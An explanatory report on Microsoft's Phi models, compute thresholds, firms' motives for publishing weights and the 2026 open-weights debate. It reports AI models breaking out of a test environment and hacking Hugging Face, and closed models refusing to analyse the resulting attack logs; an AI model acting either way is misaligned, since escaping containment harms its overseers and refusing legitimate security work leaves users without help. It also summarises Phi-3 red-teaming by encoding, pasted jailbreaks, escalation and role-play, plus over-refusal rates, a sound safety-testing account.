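### Did the benchmarks flatter Phi?

A model trained on text designed to resemble exams may score well on exams but perform poorly on other tasks. Its training data may also include the exam questions themselves, since benchmark problems circulate on the web and can get in directly or through the model that writes the synthetic text.

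Microsoft has a good answer to the second worry. Abdin and colleagues tested Phi-4 on the American school maths competitions of November 2024. They had collected all their training data before the competitions took place, and they finalised the model's settings before running the test. Phi-4 outscored much larger models, including closed ones. The researchers excluded models that reason at length before answering, such as Alibaba's QwQ, because those cost about ten times as much to run.

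But Phi's training data prepares a model for tests like maths competitions, so doing well in one doesn't show that Phi-4 is good at anything else. Microsoft's own results suggest that Phi-4's abilities are uneven. On SimpleQA, which asks short factual questions, it scored 3.0, against 20.9 for the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.3 and 39.4 for GPT-4o. Size explains much of this gap, because a small model has less room to store facts, and Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 of the same size scored only 5.4. But Phi-4 also scored 63.0 on a test of following precise instructions, against 78.7 for the same Qwen model, and size doesn't explain that difference.

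Some of the comparisons also depend on how the tests were run. In Microsoft's evaluation, Phi-4 led Llama 3.3 by 14 points on competition maths problems, but Microsoft notes that Llama had trouble with the strict answer format. With Meta's own reported score for Llama, the lead is about three points. Abdin and colleagues claim that Phi-4 performs strongly for its size, especially in reasoning. The evidence supports that claim, but it doesn't justify treating Phi-4 as a general replacement for a model several times larger.

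### Testing and retraining Phi-3

*Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* describes the cycle, which Microsoft calls "break-fix", used to teach the 2024 models to refuse harmful requests. The developers fine-tuned models on examples of safe behaviour, tested them on benchmarks and passed the best ones to a separate red team. The red team reported the harmful responses it could still elicit, the developers wrote new training examples to address them, and the cycle repeated.

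The red team played two kinds of attacker. One simply asked for harmful content, either in a single prompt or over a conversation that GPT-4 conducted automatically. The other used common tricks, such as encoding the request, pasting in a known jailbreak prompt, or starting innocently and escalating. The tests covered phishing and cybersecurity, hate speech, bias, sexual content, violence, and content about current events, but not biological or chemical weapons.

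After several rounds the models produced on average 75% less harmful content in response to the red team's prompts. That is a large improvement, though partly on the kinds of attack that the developers had been training against. A public benchmark of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts gives a more mixed picture:

| Model | Harmful prompts refused | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|
| Phi-2 (2.7 billion) | 1.5% | 0.4% |
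| Phi-3-mini (3.8 billion) | 75.0% | 23.2% |
| Phi-3-small (7 billion) | 96.5% | 26.4% |
| Phi-3-medium (14 billion) | 79.0% | 12.4% |
| Llama 3 (8 billion) | 81.5% | 2.4% |

Phi-3 was far more cautious than Phi-2, but its two smaller versions refused about a quarter of harmless requests. Microsoft says that Llama 3 "slightly outperforms" Phi-3-medium here, which understates the gap, since Llama refused a fifth as many harmless prompts. The red team also used extended role-play to get the later Phi-3.5-MoE to produce sexual and violent content, fake news and hate speech in all four languages it tried.

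All these figures are for the models as Microsoft released them. Microsoft encouraged developers to fine-tune the models and told them to add their own safeguards, but it published no scores for copies that others had fine-tuned.

### Why few people objected

Phi drew no response comparable to the letter that two senators sent to Mark Zuckerberg about LLaMA. Microsoft would say there was little to object to. It judged that releasing Phi-3 "does not have a meaningful impact on marginal risk", because larger models and other information were already available. That judgment was reasonable in 2024, when anyone who wanted an open model for fraud or malware could download a more capable one. Phi models also store few facts, so they are unlikely to be much help with anything that requires specialist knowledge. Microsoft had also chosen Phi's training text for educational value, which may have excluded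 some dangerous material, though that wasn't the purpose.

Like Nick Clegg's defence of Llama 2, this judgement may not hold for more capable models.

### How much computation Phi-4 took

A standard approximation gives the computation needed to train a language model:

training compute ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens

The result is in FLOP, or floating-point operations, which are single additions or multiplications. For every token, each parameter takes part in about two operations when the model makes its prediction and about four more during training to calculate how to adjust that parameter. *UberWeb* (2026) applies the formula to a range of small models. It counts only the active parameters in models that, like GLM-5.2, use only some of their parameters for each token.

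Phi-4 has 14 billion parameters, and Abdin and colleagues put its main training at about 10 trillion tokens:

6 × (14 × 10^9) × (10 × 10^12) = 8.4 × 10^23 FLOP

The hardware provides a check on the formula's estimate. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) records 21 days of training on 1,920 of Nvidia's H100 chips. At their theoretical maximum of about 10^15 operations a second each, the chips could have performed about 3.5 × 10^24 operations in that time, so the estimate implies that they ran at roughly a quarter of full speed, which is plausible. A Microsoft web page, *Phi-4-Reasoning-Vision handling everyday vision-language tasks*, gives only 400 billion tokens for Phi-4, which would make the estimate 25 times smaller, but that number seems to be the amount of synthetic text in the collection, not the total that the model processed in training.

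The formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, the same figure Meta reports in *The Llama 3 Herd of Models*. Lawmakers have mostly used two thresholds, 10^25 and 10^26 FLOP, and the table compares these models with the lower one.

| Model | Parameters | Training tokens | Compute (FLOP) | Share of 10^25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| phi-1 (2023) | 1.3 billion | 51 billion | 4 × 10^20 | 0.004% |
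| PaLM (2022) | 540 billion | 780 billion | 2.5 × 10^24 | 25% |
| Phi-4 (2024) | 14 billion | 10 trillion | 8.4 × 10^23 | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 405B (2024) | 405 billion | 15.6 trillion | 3.8 × 10^25 | 380% |
| Qwen3-8B (2025) | 8 billion | 36 trillion | 1.7 × 10^24 | 17% |

*Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) gives the figure for PaLM, a Google model. PaLM's programming version solved 35.9% of HumanEval, well short of phi-1, after roughly 6,000 times as much training computation. Phi-4 used about one forty-fifth as much as Llama 3.1 405B and equalled or beat it on many reasoning tests. Llama falls between the 10^25 and 10^26 lines, while Phi-4 is far below both. A 14-billion-parameter model like Phi-4 would need about 119 trillion training tokens to reach even the lower line.

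### What a compute threshold misses

The capability developers can get from a given amount of training computation changes over time. Phi-3-medium and Phi-4 are the same size and came out eight months apart. Phi-4 scored 80.4 on competition maths, up from 44.6, and 56.1 on graduate-level science questions, up from 31.2. Longer training may account for some of the improvement, but both models are well under the compute threshold. If the trend continues, small models will eventually be able to do things that worried lawmakers when only the largest models could do them, and a fixed threshold won't cover those small models.

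Older models can also improve after release. VentureBeat's *Microsoft launches Phi-4-reasoning-plus, a small, powerful, open weights reasoning model* reports that Microsoft made that version by training Phi-4 on 16 billion more tokens and about 6,400 maths problems. By the formula, the tokens added less than 0.2% to Phi-4's training compute. The 200 billion tokens of images and text used to train the 2026 vision model added about 2%. Anyone can train an open-weight model further in this way, even years after its release and even if no threshold ever covered it. Llama 3.1 405B will always be above the 10^25 threshold, although well over a hundred models now outperform it.

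The simple formula also leaves out the computation used to train GPT-4o and the other models Phi learned from. A developer with a strong teacher model can therefore produce a capable small model whose own training run looks modest.

A compute threshold is still useful as a first filter. Regulators have to choose which models to examine before anyone knows what the models can do, and a developer can work out the compute before training starts from the model's size and the amount of training data. Testing for dangerous abilities is slow and expensive, and nobody could do it properly for every model on Hugging Face. New abilities are also most likely to appear first in the largest training runs. Phi supports this, since Microsoft relied on larger models to write and grade its training data. Examining large models therefore gives some warning of what small ones may be able to do later.

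The warning is only useful if someone then checks the small models. Lowering the compute threshold is a clumsy way to make that happen, because a threshold low enough to include Phi-4 would also include Qwen3-4B, which has less than a third as many parameters but took slightly more computation to train. It makes more sense to use compute to decide which models to test first, and to include a smaller model if testing shows that it can do something dangerous.

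## Why do large firms publish weights, and why do they sometimes stop?

Microsoft and Meta paid to train Phi-4 and Llama 3.1 405B and then gave both models away. These firms earn their money in different ways, and what a firm sells is a good guide to what it publishes. Firms usually give other reasons for such releases, such as access, innovation and American leadership, and many of the people who give these reasons probably believe them.

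A firm deciding whether to publish a model has already spent the training money and can't get it back. Patience (2026), in *Meta Reopens Its Models*, therefore asks what each company gives up by publishing. A firm that sells access to a model gives up a lot, because hosting companies can offer the same weights for little more than the cost of running them. A firm that sells something else may give up almost nothing, and may even gain if the model and the other product are complements, which are things people use together, such as printers and ink. When one gets cheaper, people buy more of the other.

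### What the firms sell instead

Meta sells $59.36 billion of advertising a quarter, according to the marketing news site PPC Land, so a good free model undercuts its rivals' sales and not its own. Patience thinks the 30-billion-parameter Muse Glimmer cost the company "almost no revenue it was realistically going to capture". Meta had little chance of winning paying customers with a model of that size against Google's Gemma, Alibaba's Qwen and the French company Mistral. He expects Glimmer to lower prices for routine work such as sorting and summarising text, but not for the hardest tasks.

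Meta also saves money when a model runs on the user's own machine, because it doesn't have to serve the request. An assistant that works all day needs to see files, calendars and the screen, access that Apple and Google keep from other companies' apps. Patience sees open weights as Meta's way onto hardware where it can get that access. However, Meta learns nothing about how people use a downloaded model, and it values that information enough to offer a steep discount to customers of its hosted service who let it train on their prompts.

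Nvidia is the clearest case of a firm giving away a complement to what it sells, which is chips. Data-centre products brought in about $115 billion of its $130.5 billion revenue in the year to January 2025. In July 2026 Nvidia and Microsoft led an industry letter that praised open weights as accessible, adaptable and good for American leadership. Shepard (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft lead call for open-weight AI models after Kimi*, adds that wider use of AI drives up chip sales. Nvidia doesn't need people to choose its own Nemotron models, since Qwen and Llama run on the same chips. If thousands of organisations ran their own models, Nvidia would also depend less on a few huge customers, some of which, like Google, design chips themselves. Nvidia publishes much of Nemotron's training data, which most firms keep secret, possibly because the data helps other people train models, and training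 takes a lot of chips.

Microsoft and Alibaba rent out computing power. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, took in more than $75 billion in the year to June 2025, and it earns money from hosting a model whoever made it. It sells access to OpenAI's closed models and also offers other firms' open ones. Hosting income explains Microsoft's enthusiasm for open weights in general better than it explains Phi, which is small enough to run on a laptop without the cloud. Phi makes more sense as a model for Windows, which includes a version of it.

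Alibaba fits the hosting explanation more closely. It publishes Qwen models in many sizes but has kept some of its largest, such as Qwen3-Max in September 2025, for its own cloud service. A company can start with a free Qwen model and move to a paid one when it needs more. Alibaba said in February 2025 that it would spend 380 billion yuan (about $52 billion) on cloud and AI infrastructure over three years, and it needs customers for that capacity. But Amazon can host the free Qwen models too, so companies that use them don't have to use Alibaba's cloud.

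Google publishes Gemma and sells access to its stronger Gemini models. Google says it builds Gemma from the same research as Gemini, and a developer who learns to work with Gemma may later pay for Gemini. Patience thinks Google stands to lose mostly developers' attention to Muse Glimmer, and he notes that Meta chose a Gemma 4 model as one of the two rivals to compare with Glimmer. Attracting paying users is the hardest of the commercial reasons to check, because Google doesn't report how many Gemma users become customers.

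OpenAI's case is harder to explain, because it sells access to its models. After GPT-2 in 2019, it published no open-weight language model for more than five years. In January 2025, DeepSeek published R1. Within days, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote on Reddit that the company had been "on the wrong side of history" about open source, though he added that changing this wasn't its highest priority. In August 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, of about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Before the release, it fine-tuned the larger model to test how dangerous it could be made.

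OpenAI presented gpt-oss as a way to widen access to AI built on democratic values. It also gave up very little by releasing the weights, since GPT-5, which it launched two days later, was more capable and closed. The people most likely to download gpt-oss couldn't send their data to an outside company or wanted to pay only for hardware, and many of them would otherwise have used DeepSeek or Qwen. OpenAI had already lost most of the revenue it could have protected by keeping gpt-oss closed, because rivals offered free models.

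### Freer licences for most, conditions for the largest users

Google released the early Gemma models under its own terms, which banned certain uses and let it restrict anyone who broke them. In 2026 it released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0. OpenAI had already used that licence for gpt-oss, and Meta later used it for Muse Glimmer, dropping Llama's 700-million-user clause and acceptable-use policy. Patience thinks Meta did this for computer makers and software companies, which won't build a product on a model whose licence has conditions attached.

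Some Chinese developers have added conditions for their largest users. Moonshot AI published Kimi K2 in July 2025 under the MIT licence, with an added clause requiring any product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K2" prominently. The demand is mild, but it is aimed at the same kind of company as Meta's old clause. Moonshot sells access to its own models and has no income from advertising or chips, so a large company that hosts Kimi and keeps the customers is a direct threat to it. Google has less reason to worry about who hosts Gemma.

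### Meta closes Muse Spark

Meta has changed its position most visibly of these firms. In July 2025, Zuckerberg called for care over open releases, citing "novel safety concerns". SiliconANGLE (2025) contrasted this statement with his promises of a year earlier. Meta's business had also changed. Llama 4 had flopped, and in June Meta had paid $14.3 billion for 49% of the data company Scale AI and hired its chief executive, Alexandr Wang, to lead a new laboratory.

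Meta released the laboratory's first model, Muse Spark, on 8 April 2026 without publishing its weights. The model powered Meta's own assistant, and only selected partners could use it in their own software. Kahn (2026), in *Meta unveils Muse Spark, its first AI model since hiring Alexandr Wang*, noted that this made it even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions. Kahn reports no safety reason for keeping this one closed, but Wang gave one to Bloomberg in June. He said that Muse Spark had reached high-risk levels in some areas early in its training, "particularly around bio risk" (quoted in Telecom Live, *Meta's highest paid employee Alexandr Wang 'admits' the company's previous AI policy*), and that other laboratories were running into the same problem.

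Meta had published evidence for this in April. Its *Muse Spark Safety & Preparedness Report* describes tests of whether the model could help someone make chemical or biological weapons. Meta couldn't rule this out, and rated the model "high risk" in this area before safeguards. It then trained the model to refuse dangerous requests, set up systems to detect and deter people who kept trying, and monitored for suspicious behaviour over longer periods. With these safeguards in place, Meta rated the remaining risk "moderate or lower" and launched the model.

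Only the refusals among these measures would be released with the weights, so the safety case for launching Muse Spark as a service didn't justify publishing it. Even the headline result, that Muse Spark refused 98% of dangerous biology requests on one benchmark, came from testing the deployed system, which someone with the weights wouldn't be using. This is a real safety argument for keeping the model closed, and Meta made the underlying assessment before anyone asked it to justify itself.

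The same document also contains contrary figures. Meta compared Muse Spark with three unnamed open-weight models on the steps it considers the main obstacles to building a weapon. Higher scores mean more capability.

| Obstacle | Muse Spark | Best of the three open models |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical threats | 66.7 | 53.3 |
| Biological threats | 50.0 | 56.3 |
| Carrying out the plan | 92.0 | 92.0 |

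All the scores in the right-hand column come from one open model. It scored higher than Muse Spark on biology, matched it on carrying out a plan and scored lower on chemistry. Meta had long defended its releases by arguing that they added little to what people could already get. It could have used these scores to make that argument again, at least for biology, but chose not to. Perhaps it had become more cautious, or had less reason to look for arguments in favour of publishing.

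### Five days in August

On 5 August 2026 Meta launched Muse Spark 1.2, again without weights or any mention of open source. On 10 August it published Muse Glimmer and promised to release the weights of a version of Muse Spark 1.2 within weeks. Patience reads the five-day gap as a sign that Meta was reacting rather than following a strategy. The reaction probably began earlier. Nolan reports that Zuckerberg had raised the same themes in the Wall Street Journal in July. That month Moonshot published Kimi K3, an open-weight model that it said rivalled the best from OpenAI and Anthropic, and Meta signed the industry letter.

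Zuckerberg published a letter of about 6,500 words, Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, alongside Muse Glimmer. He argued that the safest future is one in which many people and institutions hold powerful AI and keep each other in check. He wrote that the most dangerous course would be for leading laboratories to train powerful models and keep them for themselves. He defended distillation, opposed restrictions on foreign open models, and said Meta would "resume releasing some open source models soon". PPC Land counted 23 uses of the phrase "balance of power" in the letter, which never mentions advertising.

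Zuckerberg also sounded much less worried about biology than Wang had in June. He wrote that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and that this "has rarely become a significant issue". He called for humility, because history offers little guide to how likely an attack is, and said that Meta should adjust its strategy if harmful examples began to appear. His view is defensible, but it departs from the April assessment, which required safeguards because Meta could not rule out a contribution to an attack. By August he was proposing to wait for evidence of harm before changing course, which is risky because published weights cannot be withdrawn.

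His defence of distillation also fits Meta's interests, because Meta would gain from a general right to learn from other firms' models. Patience says Meta wants distillation to stay legal because it distilled Muse Glimmer from Muse Spark, but Meta owns both models and needs nobody's permission to do that. The firms with the most to lose from a general right are those whose models others most want to copy. OpenAI and Anthropic have lobbied the American government for help against large-scale distillation, as Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reports.

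Matt Lane of Fight for the Future, a digital rights group, told Fortune (2026) that Zuckerberg was right about the importance of open models, but that only Meta would benefit if everyone used AI designed by Meta.

### What the board can do

Zuckerberg wrote that no one, including him, should decide alone how superintelligence is deployed. Meta would therefore let its "independent board of directors" approve the safety criteria for new models and check each release against them. This board seems to be Meta's existing directors, or only the independent ones, rather than a new body of safety specialists.

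The board's power is narrower than some reports suggested. Under the letter, the board approves criteria that someone else may write, although SiliconANGLE wrote that it would define them. Zuckerberg didn't say whether the review has to happen before a release, or whether the directors can stop a model that fails. He also controls about 61% of Meta's votes, so he can in practice replace directors who disagree with him. He acknowledged that Meta is founder-controlled, but said that the chief executives of all the leading laboratories have extensive authority over releases. He urged them to adopt similar arrangements.

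Patience suggests that Meta designed the arrangement to reassure companies that had watched it change its licensing policy twice in six months. If so, the reassurance is limited, because directors who apply safety criteria might prevent an unsafe release, but the letter doesn't let them require Meta to publish a safe model or to keep publishing next year.

No decision by the board, on the criteria or on a particular model, appears to have become public since. The obvious time to disclose one was October, when Meta released the promised weights, but its announcement of the release doesn't mention the board.

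### The weights arrive

Meta published the weights as Muse Spark Open on 15 October 2026, nine weeks after promising them. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that the model is Muse Spark 1.2. It has 816 billion parameters and uses 42 billion of them for each token. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) says that two of Apple's Mac Studio computers with 512 GB of memory each can run it. By the rule of thumb for memory, the weights take 816 GB at 8 bits and 1,632 GB at 16, so the two machines, with 1,024 GB between them, must be running a compressed copy.

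Meta wrote its own licence for the large model, the Muse Model License, which is more restrictive than Muse Glimmer's. Its "limited commercial terms" let "many developers" use the model for free, and the rest presumably have to pay or ask permission. Within ten weeks, Meta had released a small model with almost no conditions and a large one with commercial limits, as one would expect from a company that now has something to protect at the top of its range.

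Meta gave the open version additional safety training and said that it met the thresholds in the company's framework for release. In the announcement, Meta referred readers to the model card for detailed results and promised a full evaluation report later, so people could download the weights before they could read the full case for releasing them. The announcement also doesn't explain what replaces the detection and monitoring that Meta had relied on in April. Extra refusal training is the natural substitute, but users can undo it by fine-tuning the model.

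By October Muse Spark 1.2 was no longer Meta's best model.

| 2026 | Model | Weights |
|---|---|---|
| 8 April | Muse Spark | withheld |
| 5 August | Muse Spark 1.2 | withheld at launch, published on 15 October |
| 10 August | Muse Glimmer | published at launch |
| September | Muse Spark 1.3 | withheld at launch |
| 12 October | Muse Wonder | withheld at launch |

According to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026), the company offers Muse Wonder, which it calls its most capable model, through its paid interface and its programming tool, and reserves a fuller version for the tool's subscribers. Meta published the weights of Muse Spark 1.2 three days after it released Muse Wonder. Constantin (2026), in *Meta says its new Muse model has reached the AI frontier*, reports that Meta hadn't said whether it would publish Muse Wonder's weights, and that when it launched Muse Spark 1.3 it hadn't decided whether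 to publish that model's weights.

### Does safety follow the money?

Critics suspect that large firms judge a model to be more dangerous when they want to sell it than when they want to give it away. Meta's record fits this fairly well. In 2024, when it sold no access to its models, it published its best one on the day it was ready and judged the risk low. In 2026 it had a paid service and subscriptions to sell, and data centres to pay for. It planned capital spending of at least $130 billion for the year, and its free cash flow in the second quarter was 91% lower than a year earlier. It now sells its best models and publishes an older or smaller one. OpenAI did much the same when it published the weights of gpt-oss two days before it released GPT-5, whose weights it kept private.

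But a firm that cared only about safety might follow the same pattern. People understand the dangers of the newest model least, so it makes sense to run it as a service first and publish its weights once others have caught up. Kimi K3 shows how hard it is to separate the two motives. If Moonshot was right about the model's abilities, Kimi K3 reduced the revenue Meta could expect from keeping Muse Spark 1.2 closed. It also reduced the marginal risk of publishing, because anyone who wanted a model that strong for harmful purposes could already download one. Either motive would therefore have made a firm more willing to publish in July 2026.

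Meta in effect replies that the risks were real and that it dealt with them by measuring the danger under a framework it had already published, keeping the model closed while the risk was high, and retraining it before release. Wang adds, in his remark about other laboratories, that the problem comes from growing capability and not from Meta's business model. Zuckerberg also denies that self-interest counts against the policy. He has said since 2024 that openness is good for Meta, and he thinks it is good for everyone else too.

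The first part of this reply is more convincing than the rest, because the April assessment was detailed and public and gave a sound reason not to publish the weights. But Meta hasn't shown that the danger, rather than the market, changed between April and October. Muse Spark 1.2 is a later version of a model that Meta rated high-risk without safeguards, and it is unlikely to be less capable in chemistry. Meta could argue that rivals' open models have since made the extra risk small, but its own comparison suggests that the extra risk in biology was already small in April.

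Decisions that cost a firm money are better evidence of its motives. OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019, when it had no hosted model to sell, so it can't have been protecting sales. Critics at the time suspected it wanted publicity. Still, the case shows that a firm's safety reasons for withholding a model don't always serve its revenue. Recent examples are harder to find. Meta could provide one by publishing Muse Wonder while that is still the best model the company sells, or by letting its directors block a release that Zuckerberg wants.

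## What do the firms and their critics disagree about?

Outsiders can check a firm's arguments, though its motives are hard to prove. Two documents from July 2026 contain most of the arguments now in use: an industry letter in favour of open weights, led by Nvidia and Microsoft and dated 24 July, and a reply three days later from Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Both were aimed at American officials who were considering restrictions on Chinese open-weight models because of Moonshot's release of Kimi K3 earlier that month.

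### The letter's case

Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), a joint statement, begins with the open-source programmers of the 1980s, whose movement produced software that now supports most of the internet. It argues that America's lead in AI will depend on how widely the technology spreads through the economy, not on one frontier model.

They write that open weights help with this because start-ups, universities and public bodies can build on an advanced model without training one themselves or paying frontier prices for every task. They suggest keeping the most capable models for problems that need them and using cheaper, specialised ones for everything else. This argument about access is fairly modest, since it would hold even if open-weight models always stayed somewhat behind the best closed ones.

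They also expect more competition and lower costs, because when many companies can adapt and host the same model, companies compete in cloud services, chips and applications as well as in model development. Like Zuckerberg in 2024, they say that customers gain control over their data and choice of supplier, and they add that customers own the improvements they make.

On security, the signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the developer loses control of them and modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. But they don't think prohibition is the right response. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need comparably capable models to detect, simulate and respond to attacks, and that open weights let more teams find and fix flaws. In an example from that month, OpenAI models broke out of a test environment and hacked Hugging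 Face. When Hugging Face tried to analyse the attack logs, closed models refused on security grounds, so it used open models on its own machines, according to Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026).

The signatories add that closed models aren't safe by default. Intruders can breach them, customers can misuse them, and they can fail in ways outsiders can't detect. If a whole economy relies on a few such models, each becomes a single point of failure. With open weights, a large community can examine a model's behaviour and develop safeguards for it. The signatories therefore want protections that respond to "real and demonstrated harms". That standard is sensible for harms that people can notice and correct, such as a new kind of fraud, but poor for an engineered epidemic, because the harm would be demonstrated only once the epidemic had happened. The letter discusses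 cyberattacks but never mentions biology.

Willison (2026), in *Open letters about AI development*, was surprised that the signatories supported distillation. They describe it as a common way to improve and evaluate models, and ask policymakers not to confuse it with misappropriation. They accept that "unlawful efforts to extract value from closed models" are a legitimate concern, which they would handle with targeted legal and commercial measures. They don't say what makes an effort unlawful, which is the main practical question. A company that distils its own model uses the same technique as one that collects a competitor's answers through fake accounts.

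The signatories ask the government to provide computing power for start-ups and researchers, invest in shared datasets and evaluation tools, and avoid "premature restrictions" on open models. The word "premature" leaves room for restrictions later, but the signatories don't say under what conditions they would accept them.

### From 25 signatories to more than 270

The original document has 25 signatories, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta, IBM, Mistral, Palantir and Hugging Face. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, the leading sellers of closed models, were not among them. The Next Web's *The AI giants just broke with OpenAI and Anthropic on open weights* reports that OpenAI's Sam Altman nevertheless said he was "glad to see" the support, and that Elon Musk gave his full backing although SpaceX hadn't signed.

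Reports differ on when the others joined, partly because Microsoft kept adding names to the copy on its website. PPC Land gives 77 signatories for 24 July, including OpenAI and Google. Neither company is in the original document, so that count probably comes from a later copy. OpenAI had signed by Saturday 25 July, the date of TechRadar's *OpenAI quietly signs letter from Nvidia, Microsoft, and Meta*. Axios reports that both OpenAI and Google joined over that weekend. Benzinga (2026) still listed Amazon as absent early on Monday 27 July, but it had signed by the next day, according to State of AI's *Everyone Signed the Open-Weights Letter Except Anthropic* (2026), which describes Amazon as Anthropic's largest investor.

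Willison reported 235 signatories on 2 August. Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), the same letter, lists more than 270 as of 3 August, and Microsoft has since stopped adding names. Anthropic isn't on the list.

The number of signatories shows how many companies want cheap, adaptable models, but it is weaker evidence on whether the security arguments are right. Many signatories, such as Uber, Spotify and DoorDash, are in other businesses and are more likely to buy AI than to sell it. Others rent out computing power or host models. Replit sells programming tools built on other companies' models, and its president, Michele Catasta, told Forlini (2026), in *Top AI companies say they want Chinese models to stay available*, that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure".

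Signing also required little of OpenAI and Google, because the letter doesn't commit anyone to publishing a model. Two days before it appeared, Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) reported that OpenAI and Anthropic were warning policymakers about powerful open weights. An OpenAI spokesperson told Axios that progress in Chinese open-weight models was "not an argument against openness" but did show the need for a national framework for evaluating new models. That is close to Amodei's position, even though OpenAI signed the letter and Anthropic didn't. Forlini suggests that OpenAI may have worried most about the government deciding which models companies can offer. In June, the Trump administration had effectively forced two of Anthropic's closed models off the market.

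### Amodei's reply

In Anthropic's 27 July statement, Amodei wrote that the company had "never advocated for a ban on open-weights models". He called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities a public good.

He described two fears and argued that a ban on American companies using Chinese models would address neither. His main fear is that an authoritarian government will build more powerful AI than the United States has, and use it for permanent military superiority or repression. The danger is the same whether or not that government publishes the weights, and the most dangerous model might be one that China trains in secret for its army and security services. His other fear is that people will use powerful models for cyberattacks or biological attacks, or that the models will behave in ways their developers didn't intend. He thinks open weights may raise this risk, because guardrails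 are hard to apply to them and developers can't control them after release. But the people he worries about are unlikely to be legitimate American businesses, so the ban wouldn't stop them.

He proposed three measures instead:

- The United States should refuse to sell advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China, and should act against smuggling. Amodei argues that China makes too few chips of its own to overtake American developers without them.
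- It should act against industrial-scale distillation, which takes far less computation than training from scratch and so lets Chinese developers partly escape the chip controls. In a footnote that PPC Land summarises, Amodei admits that Anthropic often identifies the accounts involved only after they have collected a great deal.
- All sufficiently capable models, open or closed, should undergo mandatory testing before release for cyber, biological and alignment risks (alignment means whether a model behaves as its developers intend). Less capable models, such as those from start-ups and universities, would be exempt. Testing would have to be global to work, and he thinks China might cooperate on biological weapons out of self-interest.

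Amodei agreed with much of the letter. He accepted that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also supported targeted legal and commercial measures on distillation, though he and the signatories might disagree about what those measures should forbid.

He dissented from the claims that open weights necessarily make safeguards easier to develop and that broad access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks the opposite is at least as likely in both cases. His example is biology, where a capable model might help someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while a defence would take years even if the work went as well as Operation Warp Speed, the American programme that accelerated Covid vaccines.

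This slightly overstates the claim he was answering. The signatories wrote that openness "may be" one of the most important paths to safety and that defenders need comparable tools, not that defenders necessarily come out ahead. The two sides were also discussing different threats. A company that finds a flaw in its software can often fix it within days, but a population exposed to a new virus has no comparable fix. Open weights could help defenders in computing and attackers in biology. In that case, both documents would be right about their own examples, but neither would justify a rule for all models.

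### Is mandatory testing a ban by another name?

Some critics think Amodei's testing rule would in effect ban open-weight models, which he says he doesn't want. Iaso (2026), in *Anthropic posted cringe on main*, a blog post by a software developer, calls his proposal advocacy for "what amounts to a ban". Masnick (2026), in *Anthropic Says It's Against A Ban On Open Weight Models*, makes the broader complaint that Anthropic wants to ban everything that makes these models good.

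The objection is serious because failing a test has different consequences for open and closed models. Meta rated Muse Spark high-risk before safeguards but could still launch it as a service, partly because it could monitor users. A developer that wanted to publish the weights of such a model would need to change them in ways that survived fine-tuning. If no such changes exist, failing the test could block an open model permanently, while a closed model might be delayed by weeks.

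Amodei would answer that testing rather than assumption should settle whether open models carry more risk and whether developers can reduce it. He pointed to new training methods that might make open weights safer, including one that Anthropic studied with AE Studio. But he didn't say what should happen to a model that fails the tests or how capable a model must be before the rule applies, so it's hard to say how many models the rule would keep from publication. It wouldn't ban open weights as a category, since most open-weight models are small and would be exempt.

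David Sacks, an investor who has advised the Trump administration on AI, objects to the idea of a testing agency, which he calls "a DMV for AI" after the offices that issue American driving licences. He predicts long queues of models awaiting approval and a handicap against China, which he says won't adopt the same constraints. Kahn (2026), in *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI'*, replies that restaurants and carmakers face safety rules and still compete, and that some of China's rules on AI-generated content are already stricter than America's. The comparison with other industries works better for closed models, because a restaurant that fails an inspection can clean its kitchen and reopen, but the developer of an open-weight model that fails a test may have no fix available.

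### The charge of self-interest

Anthropic sells access to closed models and has never published an open-weight one. In October 2025, Sacks accused it of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture here means persuading the government to adopt rules that a large company can afford and its smaller rivals can't. When Anthropic later didn't sign the letter, Sacks wrote that the company wouldn't stop "until they kneecap open source". The venture capitalist Bill Gurley said Anthropic was reluctant because open weights compete with its products, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic won't defend open weights*.

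In his July statement, Amodei acknowledged that a ban would protect American AI companies from competition but said this had never been his goal. In an August post that Kahn describes, he added that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow down frontier companies and give smaller ones an advantage. Many of the rules it has supported exempt companies below a certain revenue or training budget.

The exemptions are a good answer to concerns about start-ups, but they don't cover the rivals that threaten Anthropic most, since a developer able to publish a model like Kimi K3 would presumably fall under the rules. Anthropic also has a direct interest in action on distillation, because the White House has accused Moonshot of distilling an Anthropic model to build Kimi K3. But Amodei opposed the measure that would most plainly have shielded Anthropic from cheap Chinese competition, and his testing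 rule would apply to Anthropic's own models.

The Next Web draws an awkward comparison with June, when the American government barred foreign nationals from using Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 and the company had to switch them off worldwide. Anthropic objected that other models already had the capability that worried officials, which is the marginal-risk argument Meta used for Llama. The Next Web also gives the reply that Anthropic wanted to keep selling a model it controlled, not publish one. That is a sound distinction about control, but if the availability of similar models counts in favour of a closed release, it must also carry some weight for an open one.

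### Withholding the best models, or opening them by default

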